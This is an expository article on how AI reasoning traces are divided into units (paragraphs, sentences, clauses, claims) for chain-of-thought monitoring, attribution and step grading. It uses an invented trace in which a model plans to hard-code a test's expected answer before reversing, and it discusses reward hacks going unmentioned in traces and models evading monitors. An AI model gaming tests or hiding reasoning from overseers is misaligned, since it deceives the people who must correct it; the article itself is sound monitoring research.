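# Units of Analysis for Monitoring and Attributing Steps in AI Reasoning Traces

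## Reasoning traces and why they are cut into units

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long trace before they answer, and on a hard problem it can run to thousands of words. The people who oversee these models read traces, or have other models read them, to find out whether a model is misbehaving, which parts of a trace led to the answer, and whether the steps are correct.

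For most of this work, researchers first divide the trace into pieces. A unit is a piece that an overseer labels, scores or traces as one thing, and the field has not settled on what a unit should be. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping models once further reasoning is wasteful, surveys current ways of dividing traces and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) lists "Unit of analysis?" among the things that make reasoning models hard to interpret.

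Take this invented trace, from a model repairing a function that adds up a list of numbers:

> The test expects 17 but my function returns 15. Since the loop skips the last two entries, the sum is short by 2. I could fix the loop, but hard-coding 17 would pass the test, so I'll do that. Wait, the user asked for a general solution. Let me fix the loop instead.

Hard-coding 17 means making the function return 17 whatever numbers it receives. The test would pass, but the function would still be broken. This trace is far shorter than real ones, but cutting it into units raises the same difficulties.

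### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. With q for the question and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the trace, the probability of the whole trace is a product:

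P(t₁, …, tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each token is sampled, so the same question can lead to different traces. After "hard-coding 17 would pass the test", one run might continue with "so I'll do that" and another with "but that would be cheating". In the formula, each token's probability also depends on all the tokens before it, not only the nearest ones. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, give this dependence as the reason the computation behind a trace is hard to break into parts.

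Nothing in the procedure marks the end of a step. The model produces a blank line between paragraphs as it does any other text, and it is the reader who treats that line as a boundary. The token is a natural unit but a poor one for most purposes, because little can be said about what "by" contributes in "short by 2". Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit, arguing that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. The 20 traces they studied, from a mid-sized open model working on difficult mathematics problems, averaged 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences, or roughly 29 tokens per sentence.

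### Why overseers read traces

A monitor is a person or, more often, a second model that reads a trace and flags whatever its instructions tell it to look for. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect monitors to catch something. The first, necessity, comes from the Transformer architecture that nearly all leading models use. A Transformer passes each token upwards through a fixed stack of layers, and the upper layers' results can reach the lower layers only through the token the model writes, which enters at the bottom on the next round. A long enough chain of consecutive calculations therefore has to pass through the text, which the model uses as scratch memory. The second reason, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity is the stronger reason, because a tendency can change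 with the next round of training.

Monitoring has had practical successes. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that reading traces had exposed models subverting tests in coding tasks, as the model in the example trace nearly does. Later that year, the company built 13 evaluations of monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that in almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Developers now use the method routinely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed monitoring of full trajectories, including traces, among the safeguards on the model's internal development and use. The company also monitors all external use in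 which the model operates tools.

The same overview reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its trace. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the company's ability to rely on trace monitoring "progressively diminishing". Pachocki says this is because reasoning now mixes with supervised communication, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Training can also push information out of a trace. Google examined a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the trace itself came under training pressure. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, according to the passage of Google's safety card that Cheng (2026)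 quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

No choice of unit can recover what a trace leaves out. If the example lacked its third sentence and the finished code simply returned 17, cutting the remaining text more finely would not recover the plan, because no paragraph, clause or claim would contain it. The necessity argument shows only that the relevant information must be somewhere in the trace and leaves open whether people can understand it, as Google DeepMind's alignment researchers point out in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026).

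### What overseers need a unit for

A single verdict on a whole trace is awkward for the example, which contains a plan to cheat and a later decision to drop it. A monitor that judges the trace as a whole may well classify it as harmless, while one that judges each sentence will probably flag the third. Both results are defensible, and which one a developer gets depends partly on the unit. A reviewer who receives a flag on a trace of 144 sentences will also want to know where to look.

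Attribution means estimating how much one unit affected later units or the final answer. Researchers usually do this by resampling, which means stopping the trace partway and having the model continue from there many times. Macar and colleagues describe the trace up to a given sentence as defining a probability distribution over possible continuations. Researchers can estimate a sentence's influence by comparing the continuations with and without it, and Bogdan and colleagues turn this estimate into a score called counterfactual importance.

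The choice of unit determines where a trace can be cut. If the third sentence of the example raises the chance of hard-coding, a researcher working in sentences can attribute the increase to that sentence, but cannot tell whether it came from noticing the shortcut or from deciding to take it. Finer cuts require more continuations. At 100 continuations per cut, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 if it is cut at each sentence and 420,800 if it is cut at each of its 4,208 tokens.

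Grading means judging whether each step is right. Developers need graded steps to train process reward models, which score every step of a solution and not only the final answer. PRM800K, a large collection of mathematics solutions that people graded step by step, uses line breaks to separate the steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites PRM800K to defend cutting at paragraph breaks, but acknowledges that explicit validation of any way of cutting remains limited. A person grading the second sentence of the example has to give one mark to a statement about the loop, a statement about the sum, and the word "since" that connects them. If both statements are true but the connection fails, it is hard to choose a mark.

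### Segmentation and extraction

The two ways to get units from a trace are segmentation and extraction. Segmentation cuts the text into consecutive, non-overlapping spans that together make up the whole. Extraction produces rewritten statements from the text, which need not cover all of it or keep its wording. Paragraphs, sentences and clauses come from segmentation, while claims and inferential moves usually come from extraction. A claim is a proposition asserted in the trace, worded so that a reader can judge it without the surrounding text. An inferential move is the step from premises to a conclusion, as distinct from the premises and conclusion themselves.

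| Unit | Method | Number | In the example trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | Segmentation | 1 | The whole trace |
| Sentence | Segmentation | 5 | One for each full stop |
| Clause | Segmentation | about 9 | The test expects 17 / but my function returns 15. / Since the loop skips the last two entries, / the sum is short by 2. / I could fix the loop, / but hard-coding 17 would pass the test, / so I'll do that. / Wait, the user asked for a general solution. / Let me fix the loop instead. |
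| Factual claim | Extraction | about 6 | The test expects 17; the function returns 15; the loop skips the last two entries; the sum is short by 2; hard-coding 17 would pass the test; the user asked for a general solution |
| Inferential move | Extraction | about 3 | From the skipped entries to the shortfall; from "would pass the test" to the decision to hard-code; from the user's request to the decision to fix the loop |

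The lower three counts are approximate because reasonable people would count differently. "Wait" could count as a tenth clause. "I could fix the loop" might count as a seventh claim, about what is possible. Subtracting 15 from 17 could count as a fourth move.

The clause "so I'll do that" can't be interpreted on its own, because "that" refers to hard-coding 17. The same words would be harmless after "I could fix the loop". Yet this clause contains the decision to cheat, so it is the most important one for a monitor to catch. The list of factual claims omits the decision, because a decision is neither true nor false. A fact-checker could therefore find all six claims true without learning that the trace contained a plan to cheat.

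"Short by 2" is correct, since 17 minus 15 is 2, but the reason given for it depends on an unstated premise. Skipping two entries makes a sum short by 2 only if those entries add up to 2, and the trace never gives their values. Segmentation cannot supply the premise because it only divides the existing text. An annotator doing extraction can add it, but risks crediting the model with a thought that played no part in its computation.

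Units can also nest. *When2Think* (2026) uses a scheme from Lu and colleagues in which a trace is a sequence of "thoughts", each following one line of argument and containing several smaller steps. Words such as "Wait" signal the move to a new thought. Under this scheme, the example has two thoughts, with the break after the third sentence.

### Five tests for a good unit

Most of what researchers ask of a unit comes down to five tests:

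1. Independent annotators find the same boundaries.
2. The unit does one job, such as reporting a fact or announcing a plan.
3. A reader can judge it without much of the surrounding text.
4. Removing it, or resampling the trace from where it begins, makes sense.
5. There are not too many of them.

Some requirements for units appear in the instructions that researchers give to whoever cuts the trace, often a language model. The instructions in *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, call for chunks that have one distinct purpose and that a reader can interpret without the rest of the trace. They also call for merging consecutive small chunks that have the same label. These requirements are sensible but hard to meet all at once.

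Annotators can agree most easily on cuts at blank lines, which a program can find without error. But the example has no blank line, so this method leaves a single unit that holds a diagnosis, a plan to cheat and a reversal. Cutting by purpose avoids this but requires judgement. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) defines its unit as a plan together with its immediate execution, and requires that every sentence belong to some unit. Its rules call for starting a new unit when the strategy changes, and for merging weak sentences such as "Wait" or "Let me check" into their neighbours, especially those under about 15 words. The fourth sentence of the example opens with "Wait" and has only eight words, but it overturns the strategy, so one careful annotator might start a new unit there while another might merge it into the previous one.

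Smaller units are more likely to do only one job, but there are more of them to handle. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the steps of mathematical traces into seventeen categories of mental process, treating each paragraph as a step. In 100 randomly chosen traces, 73.2% of paragraphs fell into exactly one category. Cutting the same traces into sentences raised the share to 89.0%, but it also raised the average number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. The researchers judged paragraphs the better compromise, though someone looking for a single bad decision might prefer sentences. Even so, about one in nine sentences did more than one job, as the third sentence of the example does. The percentages also depend on the list of categories, because merging two categories can only raise the share of units that fit exactly one.

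The clause "so I'll do that" does exactly one job, but it doesn't stand alone because no reader can judge it without what came before. The obvious fix is to rewrite it as "The model decides to hard-code 17 so that the test passes", which anyone can assess on its own.

That repair causes a problem for removal and resampling, because the rewritten sentence is not in the trace and so can't be deleted from it. Deleting an original sentence can also leave later text without a referent. If a researcher deletes the third sentence and keeps the rest, the trace ends with "Let me fix the loop instead", and "instead" no longer refers to anything. Chen and colleagues avoid this by replacing a step with a corrupted version and letting the model rewrite everything after it. Very small units also let grammar affect the results. After "Since the loop skips the last two entries," the model has to write a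 consequence, so continuations from that comma partly measure how much the sentence's grammar restricts what can follow.

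## Paragraphs, transition words and sentences

The easiest way to split a trace is to have a program cut it at surface markers in the text, such as blank lines, the word "Wait" or full stops. This requires no understanding of the reasoning and produces the same cuts every time. Some rules also use the probabilities the model computed while generating the text. Even the short example trace yields between one and five pieces, depending on the rule.

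### Blank lines

The most common rule splits a trace wherever the model has written two newline characters in a row, which create a blank line. *TRACES* represents a trace as a sequence of tokens y₁ to yₙ and uses r₁, r₂ and so on for the positions where a chosen delimiter occurs. Step i is the text from position rᵢ₋₁ to position rᵢ. Any string could serve as the delimiter.

The practice of splitting traces at line breaks goes back to PRM800K, a set of graded solutions that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. They had trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line, so that the steps would be easy to separate. Researchers have since applied the convention to reasoning models, whose blank lines don't necessarily separate steps. *TRACES* cites Lightman and colleagues among the works that adopted the practice, and defends it on the grounds that many different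 models write blank lines between thoughts unprompted and that most recent work already splits there. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show that a paragraph is a step.

The pieces this rule produces are also usually shorter than the word "paragraph" suggests. In *TRACES*, they averaged between 28 and 46 tokens, depending on the model and question set, while the sentences in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 29. Reasoning models put blank lines around very short pieces of text. In the traces that Chen and colleagues labelled, some steps consist of only one equation, one list item or the words "Let me start over."

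Splitting at blank lines can break up a list that is easier to grade whole. In one of those traces, the model writes that two conditions must hold for the letter G to appear in a word, then gives them as a numbered list. The blank-line rule turns this into three steps. The first only introduces the conditions, so a grader who saw it alone could not mark it right or wrong. The model then discusses one condition and leaves out the other, which is easiest to notice when the list is in one piece.

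*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with code, multi-line algebra and lists of cases. Its system has several models judge a trace and cite the numbered step in which each mistake occurs, so it needs steps that a judge can sensibly cite. It splits the trace at a blank line only if the last character before it, ignoring white space, is a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Lines of code and displayed equations rarely end in those marks, so most of them stay together.

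This rule only partly fixes the problem. In the list about the letter G, the announcement ends in a colon, so it joins the first condition, but that condition ends in a full stop, so the second still becomes a separate step. The rule also doesn't cut where a closing bracket or quotation mark follows the full stop. Nor does it help with a model that separates its steps with single line breaks, a weakness of relying on blank lines that Wang and colleagues point out. Their benchmark results don't measure how well the rule works, because they scored their system on the step boundaries that came with the benchmarks.

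They also considered asking a strong language model to mark the steps, but decided against it because the model would put the marks in different places on different runs and might alter the trace's wording while copying it. They would like a specialised model trained only to find step boundaries.

The survey in *TRACES* covers these options and a few more. It sorts existing practice into four groups:

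- Some researchers cut at tokens or sentences. The objection is that a step in a hard mathematics problem often takes several sentences.
- Others cut at blank lines, the most popular choice.
- Others cut while the model is writing. They instruct it to produce a special marker between steps, or they cut where its uncertainty is high. Markers add text to the trace, and models make mistakes with them because they had no training in the task.
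- Others give the finished trace to a model and ask it to list the steps, which makes every later result depend on that model's judgement.

### Transition words

Blank lines separate pieces of text whether or not the reasoning changes direction. To find changes of direction, one can split the trace at words that signal them. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) uses a fixed list of these markers, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Each marker becomes the start of a new piece. A trace with no markers stays whole, and joining the pieces restores the original text exactly.

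If "Wait" is the only marker that applies, the example trace splits in two, just before the change of mind. But the result is sensitive to details of the list. "But" is another obvious candidate, and a program that ignored capital letters would find it twice in the example:

> The test expects 17 / but my function returns 15. Since the loop skips the last two entries, the sum is short by 2. I could fix the loop, / but hard-coding 17 would pass the test, so I'll do that. / Wait, the user asked for a general solution. Let me fix the loop instead.

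The second "but" is a good place to cut because the plan to cheat begins there. The first "but" only contrasts two numbers, and cutting there leaves a piece that starts in the middle of one sentence and ends in the middle of another.

Hammoud and colleagues had the model finish the problem from the end of each piece of a trace and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of competition problems and 10% on another, compared with using the single answer at the end of the original trace. The gain shows that collecting answers from many points in a trace helps, though cuts at arbitrary points might have helped as much.

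The main objection to transition words is that they depend on the habits of particular models and on human ideas about what those habits mean. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calls keyword rules "inherently anthropomorphic". A person who says "wait" has usually stopped for a reason, but a model may write the word because it was common in its training data, and then carry on as before.

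There is some evidence that phrases like "let me check" often don't mark a change in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues studied what two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, did after reaching a first answer. Both often checked it, but most checks repeated the earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones. A rule that treats "let me check" as a turning point would have split these traces at many places where the reasoning stayed the same.

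The habits also vary between models. Chen and colleagues found no link between the amount of self-checking and correct answers in DeepSeek-R1's traces, but in traces from a newer model, MiniMax-M2, more self-checking went with more correct answers. Transition words aren't a reliable sign of errors either. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* reports that "But", "Alternatively" and "Wait" may be more frequent in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

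Defenders of keyword rules can reply that a boundary doesn't have to mark a successful change of mind. A pointless check is still a different activity from the calculation before it, and an overseer may want to label it separately. The rules can also be applied using only the text. Defenders can also suggest a stricter list. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses nine phrases, including "alternatively", "another approach" and "think differently", and counts them only at the start of a paragraph. This removes most accidental matches, such as the "but" between two numbers. However, the list leaves out "Wait", so the phrase list alone would miss the reversal in the example even if each sentence had its own paragraph.

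### Uncertainty about the next token

A model can change direction without using any of the listed words. Peng and colleagues describe a trace about regular polygons in which the model reasons about angles and arcs for a long time without progress, then switches to coordinates with the words "Let me think about the coordinates". None of their nine phrases appears. The model's probabilities do change, however, and rules based on uncertainty are meant to detect such changes.

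The usual measure is entropy. If P(v) is the probability that the model gave to token v at some position in the trace, the entropy there is

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where the sum runs over every token the model could have written. If the model is certain of the next token, H is 0. If it is evenly split among k tokens, H is log k. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens gives 0.69 and an even choice among four gives 1.39. The simplest uncertainty rule picks a threshold and cuts wherever H exceeds it. The thinking behind it is that high entropy marks a fork, where the trace could easily have gone another way.

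Entropy can mislead because it measures uncertainty about tokens, and many tokens mean the same thing. Ielanskyi and colleagues call this the trap of synonyms. Suppose that after "the sum is" in the example, the model is evenly split among "short", "low", "off" and "down". Each would lead to "by 2" and then to the same reasoning, but the entropy is 1.39. If the model is evenly split after "hard-coding 17 would pass the test" between "so", which leads to cheating, and "but", which leads to a refusal, the entropy is only 0.69. A threshold of 1 would split the trace at the choice of adjective and miss the decision about whether to cheat.

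The survey in *TRACES* also criticizes entropy rules because they often cut between equations that belong to one derivation and because they need the model's internal probabilities. Outside researchers have those probabilities for open models but generally not for closed ones, some of which release only a summary of the trace.

### Hybrid rules

The obvious way to handle synonyms is to use layout to find possible cuts and entropy to choose which to keep. Uncertainty about which adjective comes next then can't split a sentence in the middle.

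Ielanskyi and colleagues do this by merging segments. During training, their method distributes the reward for a correct answer among the parts of a trace, and each additional part requires more computation. They first split the trace at a generic marker such as a newline. Then they add up the entropy of each pair of neighbouring segments, merge the pair with the lowest total, and repeat until they reach the number of segments they want. In one analysis, the maximum was 40 segments.

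Suppose each of the example's five sentences is on its own line, with invented total entropies of 1, 2, 6, 1 and 3. The neighbouring pairs add up to 3, 8, 7 and 4, so the first two sentences merge. That leaves segments of 3, 6, 1 and 3, whose pairs add up to 9, 7 and 4, so the last two merge. If the target is three segments, the process stops there, with the diagnosis in the first segment, the plan to cheat in the second and the change of mind in the third.

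The neat result comes from the invented numbers, and a real trace may not divide so well.

Total entropy grows with length, so the procedure tends to merge short, predictable segments and make the amount of uncertainty similar across segments. That suits the training method, but the resulting segments aren't necessarily steps in the reasoning. The experiments compare the whole method with standard training, so they don't isolate the effect of the cutting rule.

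Peng and colleagues want to train models not to abandon promising lines of reasoning, so they need to find where a model switches. They treat every blank line as a candidate and keep it if the next paragraph opens with one of their nine phrases, or if entropy exceeds a threshold both at the end of one paragraph and at the start of the next.

They set the threshold separately for each model. They sampled 60 responses, tried thresholds in ascending order, and judged whether the boundaries detected at each threshold were genuine switches. People judged the clear cases and a language model judged the ambiguous ones. The chosen threshold was the lowest at which at least 80% of detected boundaries were genuine. The thresholds for the four models were 1.3, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.2. In natural logarithms, 1.3 corresponds to an even choice among three or four tokens and 2.2 to an even choice among nine, so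 a threshold tuned on one model may be badly wrong for another.

The 80% standard limits false alarms but doesn't measure how many switches the rule misses. The rule split the training responses into 13 to 15 thoughts each, so if the standard also held for them, as many as two or three cuts per response could be spurious.

Using both signals seems to help, though the evidence is indirect. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 2,139 tokens per response after training with both signals and more than 3,500 with either one removed, while accuracy hardly changed. For a smaller model, removing the phrases made almost no difference to length. Peng and colleagues report that the method is not very sensitive to the threshold. That holds for accuracy, but moving Qwen3-8B's threshold up or down by 0.3 made its responses over 60% longer.

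Applied to the example trace as written, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Where it cuts | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line | At two newlines in a row | 1 |
| Blank line after end punctuation | At a blank line that follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark | 1 |
| Transition words, "Wait" only | Before each marker | 2 |
| Transition words, "Wait" and "but" | Before each marker, ignoring capitals | 4 |
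| High entropy | Where H exceeds a threshold | Depends on the model's probabilities |
| Merging hybrid | At newlines, then merges low-entropy neighbours | 1 |
| Phrase-or-entropy hybrid | At blank lines with a listed phrase or high entropy on both sides | 1 |
| Sentence | After end punctuation | 5 |

### The case for sentences

The simplest sentence rule cuts after every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or line break. It doesn't depend on how a model lays out its text. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are coherent and should mix fewer steps than paragraphs do. Sentences are also useful because each often expresses one proposition, and there are perhaps 10 to 30 times fewer of them than tokens.

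Few people would dispute that sentences are more coherent than tokens. Bogdan and colleagues add that sentences often coincide with the steps a language model extracts from a trace. This is weaker support for using sentences as the unit of analysis, because the model may be using sentence boundaries to identify the steps.

Splitting a trace into sentences also gives fewer units to analyze than splitting it into tokens. Their traces have 29 tokens per sentence, near the top of the 10-to-30 range. Paragraphs give even fewer units, so the smaller number of units is not a reason to prefer sentences to paragraphs.

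The claim that each sentence expresses one proposition is less accurate. In the example, the first sentence asserts two things, the second asserts two and connects them, and the third contains an option, a prediction and a decision. Only the last two sentences come close to expressing one proposition each. The example is invented, but its sentences are ordinary English.

Chen and colleagues split 100 traces into both paragraphs and sentences, which directly tests whether sentences mix fewer steps. In these traces, 73.2% of paragraphs and 89.0% of sentences had a single category. A typical trace had about 30 paragraphs that didn't fit one category and about 20 such sentences, but splitting by sentence added 71 units to label. In their full corpus, 82.2% of paragraphs fell into exactly one category, about 16% into two and 2% into more.

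Sentences mix fewer steps than paragraphs, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Paragraphs in the random sample of 100 traces scored nine percentage points lower than those in the full corpus, a gap more than half as large as the gain from switching to sentences.

The switch also changed the apparent content of the traces. The largest shifts were a 6.15% rise in the share of deductive reasoning and a 3.34% fall in the share of information organisation (restating or rearranging earlier results). Chen and colleagues explain that long derivations break into many sentences, whereas information organisation often takes a whole paragraph. For example, if four of a trace's ten paragraphs are deductive, and each of those four has three sentences while the others have one, deduction makes up 40% of the paragraphs but 67% of the sentences.

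Anyone comparing a study of paragraphs with a study of sentences could confuse a shift of this size with a difference between correct and incorrect traces. Chen and colleagues report as a main finding that the share of information organisation is more than four percentage points higher in correct traces than in incorrect ones. If the 3.34% is also in percentage points, changing the unit moved the share by almost as much. Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the same rule applies to both groups. Chen and colleagues found their overall patterns broadly unchanged when the unit changed, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* reports that its findings held under other ways of dividing traces.

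### Where sentences fail

Mathematical text and code often lack the punctuation that the sentence rule needs. A function or a column of equations may run for twenty lines without a full stop, and the splitter then joins all of it to the next sentence of prose. In numbered lists, the simple rule treats the full stop in "1." as the end of a sentence and produces a unit that contains only a number. Better splitters handle many of these cases with special rules, but two researchers who both say they used sentences may then have split the same trace differently.

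Some steps also span several sentences. In one trace from Chen and colleagues, the model finds that an area in a geometry problem contradicts the coordinates it has been using, concludes that the coordinates were only for drawing, and decides to start over. Each sentence is easy to label, but the correction is visible only in the sequence. A grader who saw only "Let me start over" could not tell whether the model had found its mistake or given up.

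Other sentences are too large. The third sentence of the example combines noticing a shortcut with deciding to take it, and no choice of punctuation marks will separate the two. This is a problem for researchers who map the routes a model takes by sampling many traces of the same question and grouping the sentences that mean the same thing. A sentence with two ideas belongs in two groups, and putting it in only one makes that group less coherent. Splitting these sentences into single ideas doesn't always help. When researchers used such groups to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished trace, single ideas worked only about as well as whole sentences.

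## Clauses and elementary discourse units

Separating the plan to cheat from the observation before it means cutting inside a sentence. Commas don't reliably show where to cut, because they also separate items in a list and follow words like "Wait". Linguists have developed more careful rules for discourse parsing, the task of finding how parts of a text relate, such as which part gives the reason for another. The first step is often to divide the text into pieces of about one clause each, which the parser then connects. *GDTB* (2024), which introduces a dataset for the task, lists the study of persuasion and the training of language models among its uses.

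### Rhetorical Structure Theory

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), an influential theory of discourse, came out of an attempt to program a computer to write. According to the RST site's *Introduction to RST*, a team at the University of Southern California noticed in about 1983 that no existing theory described the structure of text in enough detail to guide such a program. The team developed RST in response, and Mann and Thompson (1988) set it out in *Rhetorical Structure Theory*. RST describes a text mainly by the relations between its parts. Most relations join a nucleus, the more essential part, to a satellite that supports it or gives background. The joined parts form a larger part that can enter relations of its own, so the analysis of a whole text is usually a tree.

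Each relation has a definition that an analyst checks against the text. *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis* (Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson, 1989) gives three conditions for Evidence: the reader might not believe the nucleus as firmly as the writer wants, the reader will find the satellite credible, and understanding the satellite makes the reader believe the nucleus more. In "Since the loop skips the last two entries, the sum is short by 2," the first clause is evidence if the writer wants to convince a doubtful reader that the sum is short. If the reader already accepts the shortfall, the first clause explains its cause. The wording fits both readings, but the second is more plausible because the example trace has already compared 15 with 17.

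The theory allows a unit to be anything from a word to more than a paragraph, and Mann and colleagues call the choice of size arbitrary. In practice they used clauses, with some exceptions. A clause that serves as the subject or object of another clause is not a separate unit. Neither is a restrictive relative clause, which narrows down what a noun refers to, as in "the entries that the loop skips". They made these exceptions because such a clause is a grammatical part of the clause that contains it, rather than a separate whole related to it.

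### The segmentation rules

Carlson and Marcu, in *Discourse Tagging Reference Manual* (2001), turned this practice into detailed rules, so that a team of annotators could analyse 385 Wall Street Journal articles in a consistent way. They call the smallest building blocks of a discourse tree elementary discourse units, or EDUs. The difficulty is that a writer can put the same content into different grammar:

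- The loop skips two entries. This makes the sum too small.
- The loop skips two entries, which makes the sum too small.
- The loop skips two entries, making the sum too small.
- The loop's omission of two entries makes the sum too small.

Carlson and Marcu compare four versions of a statement about Xerox's profits. Under the manual's rules, each of the first three has two units and the last has only one, although it describes the same cause and effect. They accept that any rule involves compromises, and they put consistency first even where that meant losing some information about the discourse.

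Their main rules would cut sentences like those in a trace as follows:

| Construction | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clause | Separate unit | Since the loop skips two entries, / the sum is short. |
| Relative clause | Separate unit if it has a verb | I need the entries / that the loop skips. |
| Complement clause | Stays with its verb | I need to fix the loop. |
| Purpose clause | Separate unit | I'll run the test again / to check the sum. |
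| Clause as subject | Stays with its verb | Hard-coding 17 would pass the test. |
| Verb of saying or thinking | Separate from what follows | I think / the loop is wrong. |
| Interrupted clause | Two halves count as one unit | The loop, / which skips two entries, / is wrong. |
| Clauses joined by "and" or "but" | Separate units | I found the bug / and fixed the loop. |
| Verbs that share an object | One unit | I read and fixed the loop. |

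"To fix the loop" and "to check the sum" look alike, but the manual distinguishes them by whether "in order to" could replace "to". Restrictive relative clauses now form their own units, unlike in the earlier practice.

A clause is harder to segment when another clause interrupts it. In "The loop, which runs twice, is wrong," the relative clause separates "The loop" from "is wrong," and annotators join the two parts with a label called Same-Unit. A program that scores or deletes consecutive spans would have to handle such a unit as a special case.

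The rule for clauses like "I think" is especially relevant to traces. Such a clause is a separate unit only if the text identifies who is speaking or thinking and no infinitive follows. "It seems to me that the loop is wrong" therefore has two units, while "It seems that the loop is wrong" and "The loop is probably wrong" have one each. A researcher who counted hedges by looking for units like "I think" would miss the last two, though they express about as much doubt.

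### The example trace, clause by clause

Applied to the example trace, the rules give nine units:

| Unit | What it does | Why it ends there |
|---|---|---|
| The test expects 17 | Reports a fact | "But" starts a new clause |
| but my function returns 15. | Reports a fact | End of sentence |
| Since the loop skips the last two entries, | Gives a cause | End of the subordinate clause |
| the sum is short by 2. | States the result | End of sentence |
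| I could fix the loop, | Names an option | "But" starts a new clause |
| but hard-coding 17 would pass the test, | Makes a prediction | "So" starts a new clause |
| so I'll do that. | Announces a decision | End of sentence |
| Wait, the user asked for a general solution. | Recalls the request | End of sentence |
| Let me fix the loop instead. | Announces a new plan | End of sentence |

The rules split the third sentence into an option, a prediction and a decision. A fact-checker can test the prediction without judging the decision, and a monitor can flag the decision alone. If the trace had included "I think the sum is short by 2", the rules would also have separated the hedge from the calculation, so that a grader could mark the arithmetic by itself. But the grader would then see the claim without its hedge, and would give a hedged error the same mark as a confident one.

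The drawback of small units is clearest in "so I'll do that", which needs the clause before it. Carlson and Marcu observe that readers can generally understand a nucleus without its satellites, while a satellite often makes no sense alone. In this sentence, which leads up to the decision, an analyst would probably make the decision the nucleus and the prediction its satellite, yet the decision is the part that makes no sense alone. A full discourse analysis reduces the problem, because the relation between the two clauses shows a reader where to look for the meaning of "that". Anyone who takes only the boundaries from a discourse parser loses that relation.

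Splitting conditionals carries a similar risk. The manual divides "If the list is empty, / then the sum is 0", and a grader who sees only the second clause might mark a correct statement as wrong.

### Starting from the connectives

Annotators for the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) start from connectives, words such as "because" and "however", rather than dividing the whole text into units first. In *A Short Introduction to the Penn Discourse TreeBank*, Webber, Joshi and colleagues treat each connective as a relation with two arguments, the stretches of text it joins. They aimed to mark every connective and its arguments in a million words of the Wall Street Journal. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual* also covers relations that no connective signals.

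In the example trace, "since" joins the skipped entries to the shortfall. The annotator has to choose its sense, because "since" can express cause or time, as *GDTB* notes. "But" joins the option of fixing the loop to the prediction about the test, and "so" joins that prediction to the decision. "Instead" links the last sentence to the plan to hard-code 17, two sentences earlier.

This suits someone who wants to know the stated reason for a decision, since the arguments of "so" supply it directly. But it doesn't divide the trace into segments. The prediction belongs to two relations at once, and some text may belong to none, so a researcher can't give every part exactly one label or score. "Wait" is also not a connective in the usual sense, so a program that looked only for connectives would find no sign of the reversal until "instead", although an annotator could infer an unsignalled contrast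 at "wait".

### Equations, headings and false starts

Traces contain material that newspapers seldom print, and the manual's rules cover only some of it.

An equation such as "17 − 15 = 2" has no written verb, but a person reading it aloud would say "equals", which makes it a clause, so a column of five such equations has five units. A chained equation such as "x = 20 − 3 = 17" is harder to segment. It has two units if it is read as "x equals 20 minus 3, which equals 17", because the relative clause at the end forms a second unit, but only one if the whole chain is treated as a single piece of notation. Annotators would have to add a rule to choose between these readings.

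Headings are easier to segment because the manual already covers similar text in newspaper market listings. It treats the text before a colon as a separate unit if the text after the colon expands on the topic, as when "Dollar:" introduces exchange rates. "Numerator: 17 − 15" therefore has two units, the first of which contains no claim to judge. "The factors are: 2, 3 and 5" is a single unit because the list completes the clause.

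Suppose a model writes "The sum is— no, the loop skips two entries." The opening words are not a complete clause. Same-Unit doesn't apply, because it joins the halves of an interrupted clause, and this clause never resumes. Attaching the fragment to what follows would merge an abandoned thought with its replacement, while making it a separate unit would mean accepting units that contain no assertion.

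Whether an interjection forms its own unit depends on punctuation. "Wait, the user asked for a general solution" is one unit because a comma alone doesn't justify a split under the manual's rules. With a full stop after "Wait", there would probably be two. The guidelines for GUM, a collection of many kinds of English text that follows Carlson and Marcu's segmentation rules, treat fragments and utterances as equivalent to sentences.

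### Discourse tools on real traces

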